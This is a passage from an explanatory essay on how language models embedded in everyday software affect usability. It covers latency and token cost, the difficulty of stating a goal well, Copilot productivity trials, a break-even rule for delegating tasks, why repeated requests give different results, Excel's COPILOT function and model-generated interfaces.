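It also needs Apple's. Apple's *App schema domains* lists 13 areas in which apps can use these standard actions with Siri, including mail, files and calendars. The standard actions for spreadsheets, word processors and browsers work only in Shortcuts, Apple's app for building automations. In the forum thread *Adopting AppIntents and AppEntities for Apple Intelligence*, an Apple engineer explains that developers whose apps fit none of the 13 areas can offer Siri up to ten actions of their own. A fixed vocabulary should make calls more predictable, since every calendar app updates an event in the same terms. MCP allows any tool a developer describes, and some of those descriptions will be poor.

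### Delay, cost and where the model runs

Moving the meeting took three replies from the model, one to search, one to update the event and one to tell the owner. Each reply had to wait for the one before it. If each takes two seconds, the owner waits six, whereas dragging the meeting to a new time moves it at once. The wait is worthwhile when the meeting is hard to find or the owner's hands are busy. Apple's walkthrough gives the example of someone on a spacewalk whose iPhone has floated out of reach. Oelen and Auer's six users rated getting an answer within seconds among the most important guidelines. They ranked limiting the number of requests last, but they weren't paying for the requests.

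Per-token charges add up quickly because the model rereads most of the prompt for every reply. Suppose the first prompt has 4,000 tokens, and the growing record of calls and results brings the next two to 4,500 and 4,700. The model then reads 13,200 tokens to move one meeting. Anthropic charges for tool descriptions, calls and results, plus 286 tokens of instructions that it adds to each request when Claude Opus 5.5 has tools. Offering forty tools means paying for forty descriptions, even if the owner only ever moves meetings. Suppliers can reduce the cost by storing the model's work on the repeated part of a prompt and reusing it. MCP recommends that servers always list their tools in the same order, because a reordered list would no longer match the earlier prompt.

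The model and its tools can run in different places. Anthropic's models run on servers. A developer's own tools run inside the developer's program, and Anthropic runs others, such as web search, itself. So the calendar can stay on the owner's laptop, but the names, times and open email in the prompt still go to a server. If the model runs on the laptop, the prompt stays there too, and the model works without a connection and has no charge per token. But the laptop's memory and battery limit the model's size, and smaller models are generally worse at requests that take several steps.

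The best place to run the model therefore depends on the form. An inline suggestion has to appear before the user types the next few words and needs only nearby text, so a small local model suits it. Sorting mail can wait a minute, but it involves every message the owner receives, so there is good reason to keep it on the device if a small model is accurate enough. An agent that works through several websites will usually need a larger model on a server. The formula in 5,000 rows is harder to place because it may need 5,000 replies, which could be slow on a laptop and expensive on a server.

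## Describing a goal instead of choosing a command

The owner typed one sentence to move the meeting with Ana and didn't need to know which menu changes an event. Describing the goal helps even more when a job takes many steps, or when the user doesn't know what to look for. Someone who has never heard of a pivot table can't search a spreadsheet's menus for one, but can type "total these by customer".

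Stating a goal well still takes work. Nielsen says a usable request has to cover the result the user wants, the limits on how to get there and what the software may do on its own. "Plan my Chicago trip" gives only the result, leaving out the budget, the meetings that can't move and whether the assistant may buy tickets or only suggest them. On a conventional booking site, the user settles these questions one at a time, but when typing a request, the user has to think of them beforehand or leave them to the model.

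### The gulfs of execution, evaluation and envisioning

In the 1980s the cognitive scientist Donald Norman described using a machine as a cycle of seven stages. A person sets a goal, forms an intention, works out which actions would achieve it and carries them out. The person then perceives what the machine did, interprets it and judges it against the goal. The gulf of execution is the distance between what someone intends and the actions the machine offers, as when a spreadsheet user can't find the Sort command. The gulf of evaluation is the distance between what the machine shows and an understanding of what happened, as when a user sorts a single column by mistake and doesn't see that the names no longer match the amounts.

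In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2024) argue that language models narrow the gulf of execution but may widen the gulf of evaluation. They also point out that interface research had mostly taken for granted that users can form an intention. People work out much of what they want while doing a job by hand, but they have to imagine the job in advance when they hand it to a model. The researchers call the distance between a rough goal and a prompt that would get a good result the "gulf of envisioning", and they divide it into capability, instruction and intentionality gaps.

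Suppose the business owner has a spreadsheet of 200 invoices, with columns for the customer, amount, due date and payment date, and types "show me which customers pay late".

The capability gap is the difficulty of turning a goal into a procedure the model can carry out. Someone working through the sheet by hand would find that some invoices have no due date, that one customer appears under two spellings and that another pays in instalments, and would have to decide how to handle each. The owner who only types a request never sees those rows, so doesn't know there are decisions to make. Subramonyam and colleagues compare this to explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich without making one.

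The instruction gap is the difficulty of finding the right words. Even if the owner has decided that a few days' delay doesn't matter, "pay late", "usually pay late" and "are seriously overdue" could produce three different lists, and "overdue" might leave out everyone who has since paid.

The intentionality gap appears when the model answers. It ranks customers by their average delay, putting Brandt first at 60 days and Costa lower at 5 days. But Brandt has had one invoice, for €40, while Costa has had ten for €2,000 each. Multiplying each amount by the days it was late gives 2,400 for Brandt and 100,000 for Costa, so Costa has kept far more money out of the business. Both rankings are correct, and an owner who had built the table would probably have noticed the choice between them. An owner who typed one sentence has no standard to judge the list by. Displaying the formula would narrow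 the gulf of evaluation, but the owner would still have to decide what the list is for.

The researchers also warn that people tend to fixate on the first answer they see. The owner may ask for the list in alphabetical order or with the worst payers in red, and never question the use of averages.

This account of the gaps is a theory built from cognitive psychology. The paper applies it to three existing interfaces but doesn't measure the gaps. Newer models have probably narrowed the instruction gap most, because they handle loose wording better, but how users write their prompts still matters. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* reports experiments in which 3,750 people wrote nearly 37,000 prompts. On a task with a clear goal and fixed scoring, about half of the improvement from a better model came from people changing how they wrote their prompts. On an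 open-ended creative task, most of the improvement came from the model itself. The owner's request falls between the two, since the arithmetic has right answers but the choice of ranking doesn't.

Designers can let people point at things as well as describe them. In their survey *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude that users still struggle to write prompts and often leave out necessary detail. They list several interfaces that add direct manipulation, including a visual workspace for linking prompts together, but give no figures for how much these help. In the invoice example, the owner could select the due-date column and choose a ranking from a short menu. That would remove most of the instruction gap, and seeing two rankings side by side would at least alert the owner to the choice.

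### How many people can write a good request?

Nielsen's *The Articulation Barrier* (2023) estimated that half the population of rich countries can't write good enough requests. He also thought that fewer than 20% could make advanced use of ChatGPT, and his best guess was 10%.

The evidence for this is thin. Nielsen found no large international study of writing, so he used reading scores collected between 2012 and 2017 by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He reasoned that writing is harder than reading, so at least as many people should write poorly as read poorly. He counted everyone below Level 3 on the OECD's scale, which runs up to Level 5, as a low-literacy reader.

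The newer figures look worse by that standard. OECD's *PIAAC. Proficiency in key information-processing skills among adults* puts 27% of people aged 25 to 64 at or below Level 1 in 2023 and another 31% at Level 2, so 58% fall below Nielsen's threshold. But OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* counts only people at or below Level 1 as low-skilled and treats Level 2 as part of the middle. Readers at Level 2 can combine information from several sources, so they could very likely ask a spreadsheet who pays late. The survey also defines literacy as understanding and evaluating written texts, with no mention of producing them.

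Reading scores may be a better measure of whether people can check an answer than of whether they can write a request. Axios' *AI is masking America's "post-literate" workforce* (2026) reports that AI tools let people who read poorly complete tasks they may not fully understand. Experts told Axios that the weakness can stay hidden until someone has to make a judgement or evaluate the AI's output. If they are right, many of the people Nielsen worried about can write a request but struggle to check the reply. Nielsen now also calls evaluation the bottleneck, though he still repeats the claim about half the population.

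### An early experiment with Excel and PowerPoint

*Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana, 2024) describes people struggling both to make requests and to use the replies. Sixteen participants, none of them AI experts, attempted difficult tasks such as building an animated project timeline in PowerPoint and using linear regression in Excel to predict sales from income. Each did two tasks with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot and two with SoftAIBot, which used the same model but also looked up the software's documentation and suggested better wording for prompts. Both assistants could only give instructions, so participants had to carry out every step themselves.

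SoftAIBot gave better advice than the ordinary chatbot. The researchers rated its help as 64% accurate for PowerPoint, against 38% for the chatbot, and 66% against 45% for Excel. Participants also completed more of the work with SoftAIBot, on average 45% against 35% for PowerPoint and 55% against 40% for Excel, but neither difference was statistically significant, and nobody finished a task. The Excel difference was close to significant (p = 0.07), so a larger study might have found a real benefit.

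Ten of the 16 participants started with the sort of query they would type into a search engine. Eleven didn't know the program's terms for what they wanted, and one of them tried "flip" and "move" without knowing whether those were right. Only five used SoftAIBot's suggested wording. One participant searched PowerPoint's menus for a zigzag animation that the ordinary chatbot had invented. Even so, 12 of the 16 judged SoftAIBot's PowerPoint help accurate.

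This problem no longer arises when an embedded model can call the program's functions, because users don't have to search through menus. But the participants also couldn't tell good advice from bad in software they didn't know, and giving the model control of the software doesn't solve that.

### Time that researchers measured

Office trials are better evidence of what assistants do for ordinary work. The largest randomised one, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), covered 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A randomly chosen half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside the mail, meeting and document programs they already used. The trial lasted six months at each firm. Microsoft's software logged how long people spent in each program, so workers did not have to estimate it. Three of the four researchers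 work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

Before the trial, the workers spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Getting a Copilot licence cut this by an average of 1.3 hours, including people who hardly used the tool. For people who became regular users because of the licence, meaning that they used Copilot in at least half the weeks, the estimated cut was 3.6 hours, or 31%. They replied to about as many email threads as before, and gained nearly four hours a week in email-free stretches of at least half an hour.

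Time in meetings didn't change, although people used Copilot there more than anywhere else. Dillon and colleagues think this is because workers can reorganise their own inboxes alone but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. The median participant had only one close colleague with a licence. Another possible explanation is that people respond to easier meetings by doing more in them, but the researchers found little change in the kinds of meetings people attended.

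The logs don't measure the quality of the work. A worker who reads a summary instead of ten emails spends less time in the mail program, even if the summary omitted the one that mattered. Many workers also made little use of Copilot. By the last two months, only about 37% of those with access used it in any given week. Average use ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another, and a worker's firm predicted their use better than their earlier working habits did.

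In a much smaller test that did look at quality, the UK's Department for Business and Trade watched six Copilot users and five non-users do set tasks (*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot*, 2025). According to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*, the Copilot users produced slides more than seven minutes faster on average, but the slides were worse and needed correcting. They also analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately than the non-users. Eleven people are far too few to support firm conclusions, but the slides are a good example of a time saving that is partly lost to corrections.

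### Time that people reported

The same department gave out 1,000 Copilot licences in late 2024, about 70% of them to volunteers, and asked everyone to keep a diary for a week. Staff recorded how long each task took with Copilot and guessed how long it would have taken without it. The analysts counted the time as a loss if staff didn't use Copilot's output or did the task only because they had Copilot. That seems right, and surveys that only ask people how much time they saved are likely to miss these losses.

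Even after this correction, most kinds of task showed small time savings, with the largest in writing. Scheduling and making images took longer with Copilot, though the diaries included only 14 cases of scheduling and 22 of making images. The diaries also suggested savings on data analysis in Excel, but the observers found the opposite. Only 32% of licence holders returned a diary. The department found no evidence that the savings had raised productivity, though that wasn't its main question, and colleagues without licences hadn't noticed any improvement.

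*An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*, which the Department for Work and Pensions published in January 2026, compared 1,716 users with 2,535 non-users, using surveys from early 2025. An earlier cross-government experiment covered 20,000 civil servants and reported savings of 26 minutes a day, but its evidence is weaker because it had no comparison group.

The new headline figure of 19 minutes saved a day is somewhat doubtful. The department asked about eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information, and estimated savings of 9 to 26 minutes for each. Those estimates average 19 minutes, so the figure appears to be a saving per task rather than per day. Adding them up would give more than two and a half hours a day, yet only 30% of users said they saved even one hour.

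The size of the gap also depends on what the analysts adjusted for. Users reported spending 10 minutes less than non-users before any adjustment, and 11 minutes less after adjustment for factors such as grade, age and type of job. The gap rose to 19 minutes only when the analysts also adjusted for interest in AI. The department suggests that enthusiasts may spend longer on these tasks anyway. That may be true, but staff volunteered or were nominated for licences, and nobody recorded how they spent their time beforehand.

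Dillon and colleagues' estimate of 15 minutes is therefore better than either British figure, though it covers only email. None of these trials tested an agent like Dots or Muse, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable than those tested, so an assistant may now save more time than people saved in these trials.

### Disabled users and novices

Some users get more from an assistant than the average user does. The Department for Business and Trade found that neurodiverse staff were significantly more satisfied with Copilot than other staff were. Some staff whose first language wasn't English reported that it had improved their wellbeing and their career ambitions. In interviews at the Department for Work and Pensions, a user with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) said Copilot made it easier to focus when too many people were talking. Copilot also helped people with speech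 and language difficulties to find the right words.

This doesn't fit well with Nielsen's expectation that people with weak writing skills would be shut out. Some people who find writing hard evidently value a tool that writes for them, even though they have to type a request first. But civil servants in office jobs are a poor sample of the general population, and their satisfaction isn't evidence that they got more done. Interviewees also weren't sure that Copilot's documents and slides would meet accessibility standards. If they don't, colleagues who use screen readers may find them hard to use.

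An embedded model is more help to a bookkeeper who has never written a spreadsheet formula than to a spreadsheet expert who knows nothing about bookkeeping. The bookkeeper can say what the total should include, and will probably notice if it's wrong. The spreadsheet expert can inspect the formula but may not realise that it counts tax twice. In *It was never the keyboard*, the World Bank economist Michael Lokshin (2026) argues more generally that a lack of subject knowledge, not of digital skill, now limits what people get from AI, because they need that knowledge to direct the model and judge its output.

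His piece is a commentary, but the interviews at the Department for Work and Pensions support it. Users trusted Copilot most when they already knew the material and could see that a summary was right. But they often avoided using it for work they knew well, preferring to rely on their own expertise, so they tended to use it least where they could best check it.

### The break-even rule

A request saves time only if the work it replaces would have taken longer than stating the request, checking the result and repairing any mistakes. As a formula:

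`net saving = M − (S + C + p × R)`

M is the time the job takes by hand, S is the time to state the request, and C is the time to check the result. R is the time to repair a wrong result, and p is the share of results that are wrong. Waiting time also counts if the user can't do anything else meanwhile.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the owner takes 25 minutes to build the list of late payers by hand. If the owner asks a language model for the list instead, writing a careful request takes 2 minutes and checking the list takes 6. One list in four is wrong and needs 12 minutes of repair, which adds an average of 3 minutes per request. The total is 11 minutes, so the owner saves 14 minutes on average.

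Suppose instead that the owner throws away every wrong list and starts again by hand, so that R is 25 minutes. The average saving falls to about 11 minutes. With these figures, asking the model would still save time on average if it were wrong less than 68% of the time, provided that the owner always noticed. The tolerable error rate is much lower for short jobs. If a job takes 4 minutes by hand, and stating the goal and checking the result take 3, the model can be wrong at most a quarter of the time. If the owner only wants to sort the sheet by due date, which takes two clicks, asking even a perfect model will probably take longer.

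Whether describing a goal saves time often depends on how long the result takes to check. If the owner plans to refuse credit to everyone on the list, it makes sense to check all 200 invoices. At 10 seconds each, that takes 33 minutes, which is longer than doing the whole job by hand. One interviewee at the Department for Work and Pensions felt, after going back over Copilot's results, that it would have been better to do the work manually from the start. If the model instead puts a formula in a new column, it is no more accurate, but the owner can check its work by reading the formula and trying it on a few awkward rows, and finish in perhaps 4 minutes.

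Skipping the check makes the saving look larger. The owner spends 2 minutes and appears to save 23, but one list in four is now wrong without anyone knowing. The rule also assumes that a check finds every mistake, but people miss some.

Practice reduces S. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 89% of users taught themselves by trying things out, and many said it took time to learn to phrase requests well. Some wanted a sheet of ready-made prompts for their jobs. R is harder to predict because it depends on what the model changed. A wrong list takes minutes to fix, while an email to the wrong customer may take a phone call and an apology. For much the same reason, Nielsen expects the time it takes to correct a result to become one of the main measures of usability.

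M can be very large for a novice. An owner who can't build the table might need an afternoon of tutorials or a paid hour with the accountant, and almost any request looks worthwhile by comparison. But the same owner may be unable to check the list, and then C has no sensible value. In that case, it might be better to ask the model for the list and pay the accountant for ten minutes to look it over.

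## Why the same request can give different results

If the business owner types the same request again, even a minute later, the model may rank the late payers differently even though the 200 invoices haven't changed. The owner therefore can't safely check the list once and then rely on it, as they could with a Sort command, which gives the same order every time. Designers deliberately allow some randomness, and rounding in the computer's arithmetic adds more. The rest of the variation comes from changes to the request's wording, to the other text the program gives the model, or to the model itself.

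### Chance and temperature

Before a model picks the next piece of text, it gives every possible piece a score. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

`p(i) = exp(s(i) / T) / (sum of exp(s(j) / T) over all pieces j)`

Here p(i) is the probability of piece i, s(i) is its score and exp is the exponential function. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. The software then draws a piece at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling.

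Suppose a model is suggesting a day for a meeting and only two words are possible, "Thursday" with a score of 2 and "Friday" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, "Thursday" has a probability of 73% and "Friday" 27%. At 0.5, dividing by T doubles the scores to 4 and 2, and the probabilities become 88% and 12%. The lower the temperature, the closer "Thursday" gets to 100%. A temperature of 0 would mean dividing by zero, so at that setting software takes the highest-scoring piece every time.

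Even a small amount of chance matters in a long reply. If the top piece has a 99% probability at every step, the model picks the top piece every time in only about 13% of 200-piece replies. Once it picks a different piece, the rest of the reply can be quite different, because each piece affects the scores of the ones after it.

Someone who asks twice for product names probably wants different names, so chance is useful. Chance doesn't help with moving a meeting, so a developer might set the temperature to 0 for that task. But Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that developers can't set the temperature of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering.

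### Why temperature 0 isn't enough

Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A model's scores come from very long sums, so when two words have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can decide which word scores higher.

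In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab traces the changing order to other users' requests. A server handles several people's requests together in a batch, and the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. The owner's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The company rejects a common explanation, that the many parts of a graphics chip work at once and finish in an unpredictable sequence, because repeating one large multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip gave exactly the same result every time.

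To measure the effect, the company gave a large open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 pieces, then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". Both are true, so this difference did no harm, but the same effect could also change a fact, such as "Thursday" to "Friday". The experiment didn't measure how often that happens.

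Rounding differences affect reasoning models most, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, because an early difference can lead to a different chain of reasoning and affect whether the answer is right. The number and type of chips also affect the results.

Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers then matched, but the fix slowed the software. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, and the company said it hadn't put much work into making the new code fast. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the method into SGLang, an open-source program for running models. A developer who rents a model from a supplier can't install the fix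 and depends on the supplier to do it. A model on the owner's laptop should mostly avoid the problem, since it handles one person's requests at a time.

### Wording

People seldom remember exactly how they phrased a request last month. If the owner typed "which customers pay late" in November and types "who are my late payers" in December, the difference in wording may produce a different list.

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested this with five rewordings of each task in two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). In τ-bench, an agent handles customer service for an airline, and in GAIA, it answers questions by browsing the web and working with files. Most of the recent models did nearly as well on the reworded airline tasks as on the originals, but several did much worse on the reworded GAIA tasks. The researchers attribute this to the airline agent's small set of possible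 actions, which limits how far off course a misreading can lead it. On the open web, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start with the wrong search and base the rest of its work on the results. If they're right, users can phrase requests more freely with an embedded model that has a few well-chosen tools than with an agent that has no such limits.

Even on the airline tasks, rewording the requests made some models less accurate. The Princeton HAL dashboard page *GPT-5.2* gives that model a prompt robustness of 0.872, which means it gave about an eighth fewer correct answers after rewording. Oddly, most of the models still performed well when tools failed or dates arrived in a new format.

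Excel's COPILOT function, which Microsoft tested for about a year, let users send a request to a language model from a spreadsheet formula. Office Watch's *Excel’s Copilot() Function Can Be Dangerous in the Wrong Hands* confirmed a result that had circulated online, in which `=COPILOT("sum the numbers above")` returned 15 for no obvious reason. Adding the word "all" gave a very different result. The function could read only its prompt and any cells the user listed in the formula. This formula listed none, so the model had no numbers to add and made up an answer both times.

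Professional designers have the same trouble. *The role of large language models in UI/UX design* (Ahmed and Imran, 2025) reviews 38 studies of language models in interface design and lists "prompt instability" among the persistent problems.

### Changes the user can't see

The rest of the prompt can change even when the owner's words stay the same. "Move my meeting with Ana" may refer to Ana the accountant when her email is open, and to Ana the supplier when hers is open. Some assistants also keep a memory of the user. If the owner once asked for a shorter summary because they had a train to catch, the assistant may store that as a preference and shorten every later summary, including one of a contract.

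None of this is random, and the same complete prompt might well have produced the same reply. The result looks arbitrary because the owner sees only the sentence they typed. Designs that generate the screen itself have a similar problem, since the buttons may also move between visits.

The supplier may also change the model. In the spring of 2026, Microsoft's help page for the COPILOT function named the model behind it, a version of GPT-4.1 mini from April 2025, and warned that results "may change over time, even with the same arguments". The function couldn't use the internet then. By June, according to Microsoft's *COPILOT Function*, it could search the web, although it didn't yet show its sources. Its results could therefore also change when the content of a website changed.

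Suppliers announce some of these changes, but the people whose results are affected may not see the announcement. Microsoft's *What's New in Excel (November 2026)*, a post on the Excel blog, announced that Copilot had new models and more choice between them. An owner who doesn't read the blog may notice only that this month's list looks different.

A better model doesn't solve this, because it can get some requests wrong that the old one got right. Suppose the old model handled 90 of the owner's 100 regular requests correctly and the new one handles 94. The new model may have corrected seven of the old errors while making three new ones. The owner had probably stopped checking those three requests, because they always used to work.

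### What an average hides

Suppliers and researchers usually report a model's average accuracy, which doesn't distinguish between two very different kinds of assistant. Suppose the owner gives an assistant one task every working day, about 20 times a month, and it succeeds 95% of the time. If the runs are independent, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At least one run therefore fails in almost two months out of three, and the owner can't predict on which day.

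Another assistant might handle 19 kinds of request perfectly and always fail at the twentieth, such as changing a meeting that repeats every week. It would also score 95% if tested once on each kind, but its owner would soon learn to change repeating meetings by hand.

Researchers use two measures of success over repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If a task succeeds 60% of the time and the runs are independent, pass@5 is 99% and pass^5 is 8%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test five versions and keep one that works. Pass^k matters more to customers of an airline whose AI agent approves the same refund three times out of five, an example from Rabanser and colleagues.

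### Measurements across repeated runs

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on every task, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. They scored each task's outcome consistency as

`(2p − 1)²`

where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes out of five score 1, and so do five failures, because the agent did the same thing every time. Four successes score 0.36, and three score only 0.04. The model's result is the average over all tasks.

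Outcome consistency was low across the models and had improved little over two years of releases, while accuracy had risen considerably. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and the cost of a run also varied. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can do the same job in more ways.

Consistency also depended on the kind of task. Princeton HAL's *Agent*, the dashboard's page for GPT-5.5, gives an overall consistency of 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other, with accuracy of 79.5% and 62.8% respectively. The overall consistency score also counts how similar the steps and costs were. The lower scores are presumably for GAIA, since the researchers found that models were generally less consistent there.

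These are probably the best public measurements, but the airline benchmark had only 26 usable tasks after the researchers dropped 24 that contained errors. They also tested only one agent design on each benchmark. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors, which may be more consistent.

Toloka, which sells data for training and testing AI, disagrees about the cause. Its *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* says "flaky" is the wrong word and reports that a retry tends to give the same wrong answer, and that models from rival companies fail the same task in the same way. Toloka has an interest in finding problems that better data could solve. Still, the two accounts can both be true of different tasks, and the difference matters to the owner because running a request three times and taking the most common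 answer works only if the wrong answers vary. If failures cluster in certain tasks, the 36% figure doesn't apply, because an owner's chance of a month without errors depends mostly on the task.

### Repeatable results can still surprise

A model can be consistent and still fail most of its tasks. Princeton HAL's *Claude 3 Haiku* gives that older model an outcome consistency of 0.761 on the airline tasks, close to GPT-5.2's 0.795. But Claude 3 Haiku got only 20.5% of the tasks right, compared with 60.3% for GPT-5.2. Much of Claude 3 Haiku's consistency came from failing the same tasks every time.

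A repeatable system gives the same result for the same input, but users can't always predict that result. For example, the `mv` command is repeatable, yet a beginner who tries to move an invoice into a folder called "november" may rename the file "november" instead if the folder doesn't exist. A model that always handles "move my meeting with Ana" the same way may still handle "reschedule Ana" differently, so a user learns less from each successful request than from dragging a meeting to a new time on a calendar.

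Output can also vary in wording and still be predictable. A daily inbox summary may use different words every morning, but if it always lists the payments due and the people waiting for a reply, the user knows well enough what to expect.

It would help if models could identify which of their results were doubtful. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after every task. In recent models, especially Claude, average confidence is much closer to the actual success rate, but confidence on individual tasks is a weaker guide to which ones succeeded. On the airline benchmark, GPT-5.2 was more confident about a task it got right than one it got wrong only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A warning based on that confidence would miss many errors and flag many good results.

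### The COPILOT function in Excel

Spreadsheets are a hard test for language models because people expect a formula to keep giving the same answer until its inputs change. Suppose the owner has a sheet of expenses, with a description of each in column B and four categories in column F. With the COPILOT function, the owner could have labelled the first expense like this:

`=COPILOT("Classify", B2, "as one of these", F1:F4)`

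Excel combined the words and the contents of the cells into one prompt and sent it to a model on Microsoft's servers. According to Microsoft's help page, the result could differ every time Excel recalculated the cell. Microsoft recommended the function for summaries, sample data and labels, and ordinary formulas such as SUM for anything that needed accuracy or reproducibility. It warned against using the function for financial reports or legal documents.

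That advice was sensible but hard to follow, because formulas use each other's results. If the model labels a restaurant bill at a conference as "travel" on Monday and "meals" on Tuesday, the year's total for travel changes too. The cell with the total contains only an ordinary SUMIF, so someone reading it would have no reason to suspect that a language model had affected the result.

Microsoft also limited users to 100 of these calculations every ten minutes, so 5,000 separate formulas would have taken more than eight hours. The help page suggested passing a whole range of cells to one formula instead. This saved calls, but the model then processed all the rows together, so adding one expense could change the labels of the others.

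The function never got beyond testing. On August 13, 2026, Microsoft's *Frontier =COPILOT function in Excel will no longer be available* announced that it would be removed on September 14 and directed users to the Copilot side pane. Windows Central's *Microsoft is ditching the COPILOT function in Excel before it even launches* notes that Microsoft gave little explanation. The company said the change would "streamline" Copilot in Excel and didn't mention varying results, so it would be wrong to treat the removal as an admission that the idea had failed.

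Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* (2026) objects to the suggestion that a side pane could replace a formula. A formula stays in the workbook, updates when its inputs change and is there for anyone who opens the file, whereas a person has to read a chat answer, judge it and paste it in. The complaint is fair about convenience, but pasting is better for consistency, because a pasted label stays the same and somebody has at least had a chance to look at it. However, the workbook then has no record of how the label was produced. The side pane can also edit a workbook directly, and Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?* still advises against using it for decisions in areas such as finance and law.

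### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to store the result. Microsoft's help page told users to copy the cells and paste them back as plain values, which stops the cells from recalculating. But a stored label doesn't update when someone corrects the description beside it, and storing a wrong label keeps the error.

Restricting the output helps in a different way. If the model must choose from four categories, it shouldn't write "travel" in one row and "travel costs" in the next, which would split the total. Ordinary code can enforce the list by rejecting any other label. The model can still pick a different category from the list next time, and the new label will look as valid as the old one.

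Developers who rent a model can often request a fixed, dated version, which protects them from unannounced updates. Users of a finished program usually rely on the developer to fix the version, and the COPILOT function had no setting for it. Even with a fixed version, results can still differ because of sampling, rounding or wording. A fixed version also misses later improvements, and suppliers eventually retire old models.

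For calculations, the best remedy is to have the model write a formula or a short script once and let ordinary code run it from then on. Microsoft's *Agent Mode in Excel* (2025) describes an assistant that works this way, building workbooks out of tables, PivotTables and formulas. For the late payers, with due dates in column C and payment dates in column D, a model might write:

`=MAX(0, D2-C2)`

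This gives the number of days late, or 0 if the customer paid early, and it will give the same number for the same dates whatever happens to the model. It also contains a mistake. If an invoice is still unpaid, D2 is empty, Excel treats it as zero and the formula reports 0 days late, so the customers who never pay look like the most punctual. But the mistake is the same every time, and anyone who tries the formula on one unpaid invoice will find it. The corrected version counts up to today's date when D2 is empty:

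`=MAX(0, IF(D2="", TODAY(), D2)-C2)`

For unpaid invoices that are overdue, this gives a different answer every day, which is what the owner wants.

The remedy works only for tasks that rules can describe, and a formula of this kind cannot decide whether a customer's review is friendly. For that, the owner could have the model label each review once, store the labels and run the model again only on new reviews. However, the model may change between March and November, so an apparent rise in complaints could be partly due to that change. The owner could estimate how much by using the November model to relabel a sample of the March reviews.

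## Screens that the model designs on demand

In a generative user interface, a model produces the screen's layout and controls for each request. In the examples so far, a designer had laid out the screen, and the model filled it in or worked behind it. Litt forecast that people will describe a tool and get it on the spot, and generative interfaces do this on a small scale. They also make varying results a bigger problem, because sampling can change the buttons as well as the answers.

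### From request to screen

Suppose the business owner types "help me decide which customers to chase this week". The language model first works out a data model, a list of the things the task involves and the relevant facts about them. Here that means customers, their unpaid invoices, and each invoice's amount and due date. Ordinary code loads the real records. The language model then picks a layout and either chooses ready-made components, such as tables and buttons, or writes new ones in code. The program or browser then draws the screen.

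If the model can use only ready-made components, its output might be a short plan:

```json
{
  "template": "list-with-footer",
  "components": [
    {"type": "table", "slot": "main", "data": "unpaid_invoices",
     "group_by": "customer", "sort": "days_late"},
    {"type": "button", "slot": "footer", "label": "Draft reminder",
     "action": "draft_email"}
  ]
}
```

The `template` sets the overall arrangement, each `slot` is a place in it, and `action` names a function that the program already has. Li, Jiang and Selvaraj (2025), in *Portal UX Agent*, describe a system of this kind from Microsoft as two functions:

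`c = f(s)` and `y = g(c)`

The model f turns a request s into a plan c, and ordinary drawing code g turns that plan into a screen y. Code checks the plan against a schema before drawing anything. Because g always draws the same plan in the same way, any variation in the design comes from f.

*Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's system, which gives the model far more freedom. The model can search the web and generate images, and it writes a complete web page in code. Small programs repair common faults, and the user's browser displays the result. An early prototype's instructions, about 3,000 words long, required the model to build a working clock even if someone only asked for the time, and banned buttons that do nothing.

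### Free code or tested components

A model that writes free-form code can produce almost anything a browser can show. When someone asked Google's system to explain fractals in depth, it built a page with a dimension calculator and two linked drawings that responded to the mouse, features that no company would keep in its component library.

The usual complaint about letting a model write interface code freely is that the code breaks. The Microsoft researchers report that this approach produces more malformed pages and inaccessible elements, but they give no figures. Google's figures suggest that the problem has shrunk. On one set of prompts, 60% of pages from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had output errors, while pages from Gemini 2.5 Flash and the newer models tested had none. Google's researchers say errors still occur occasionally.

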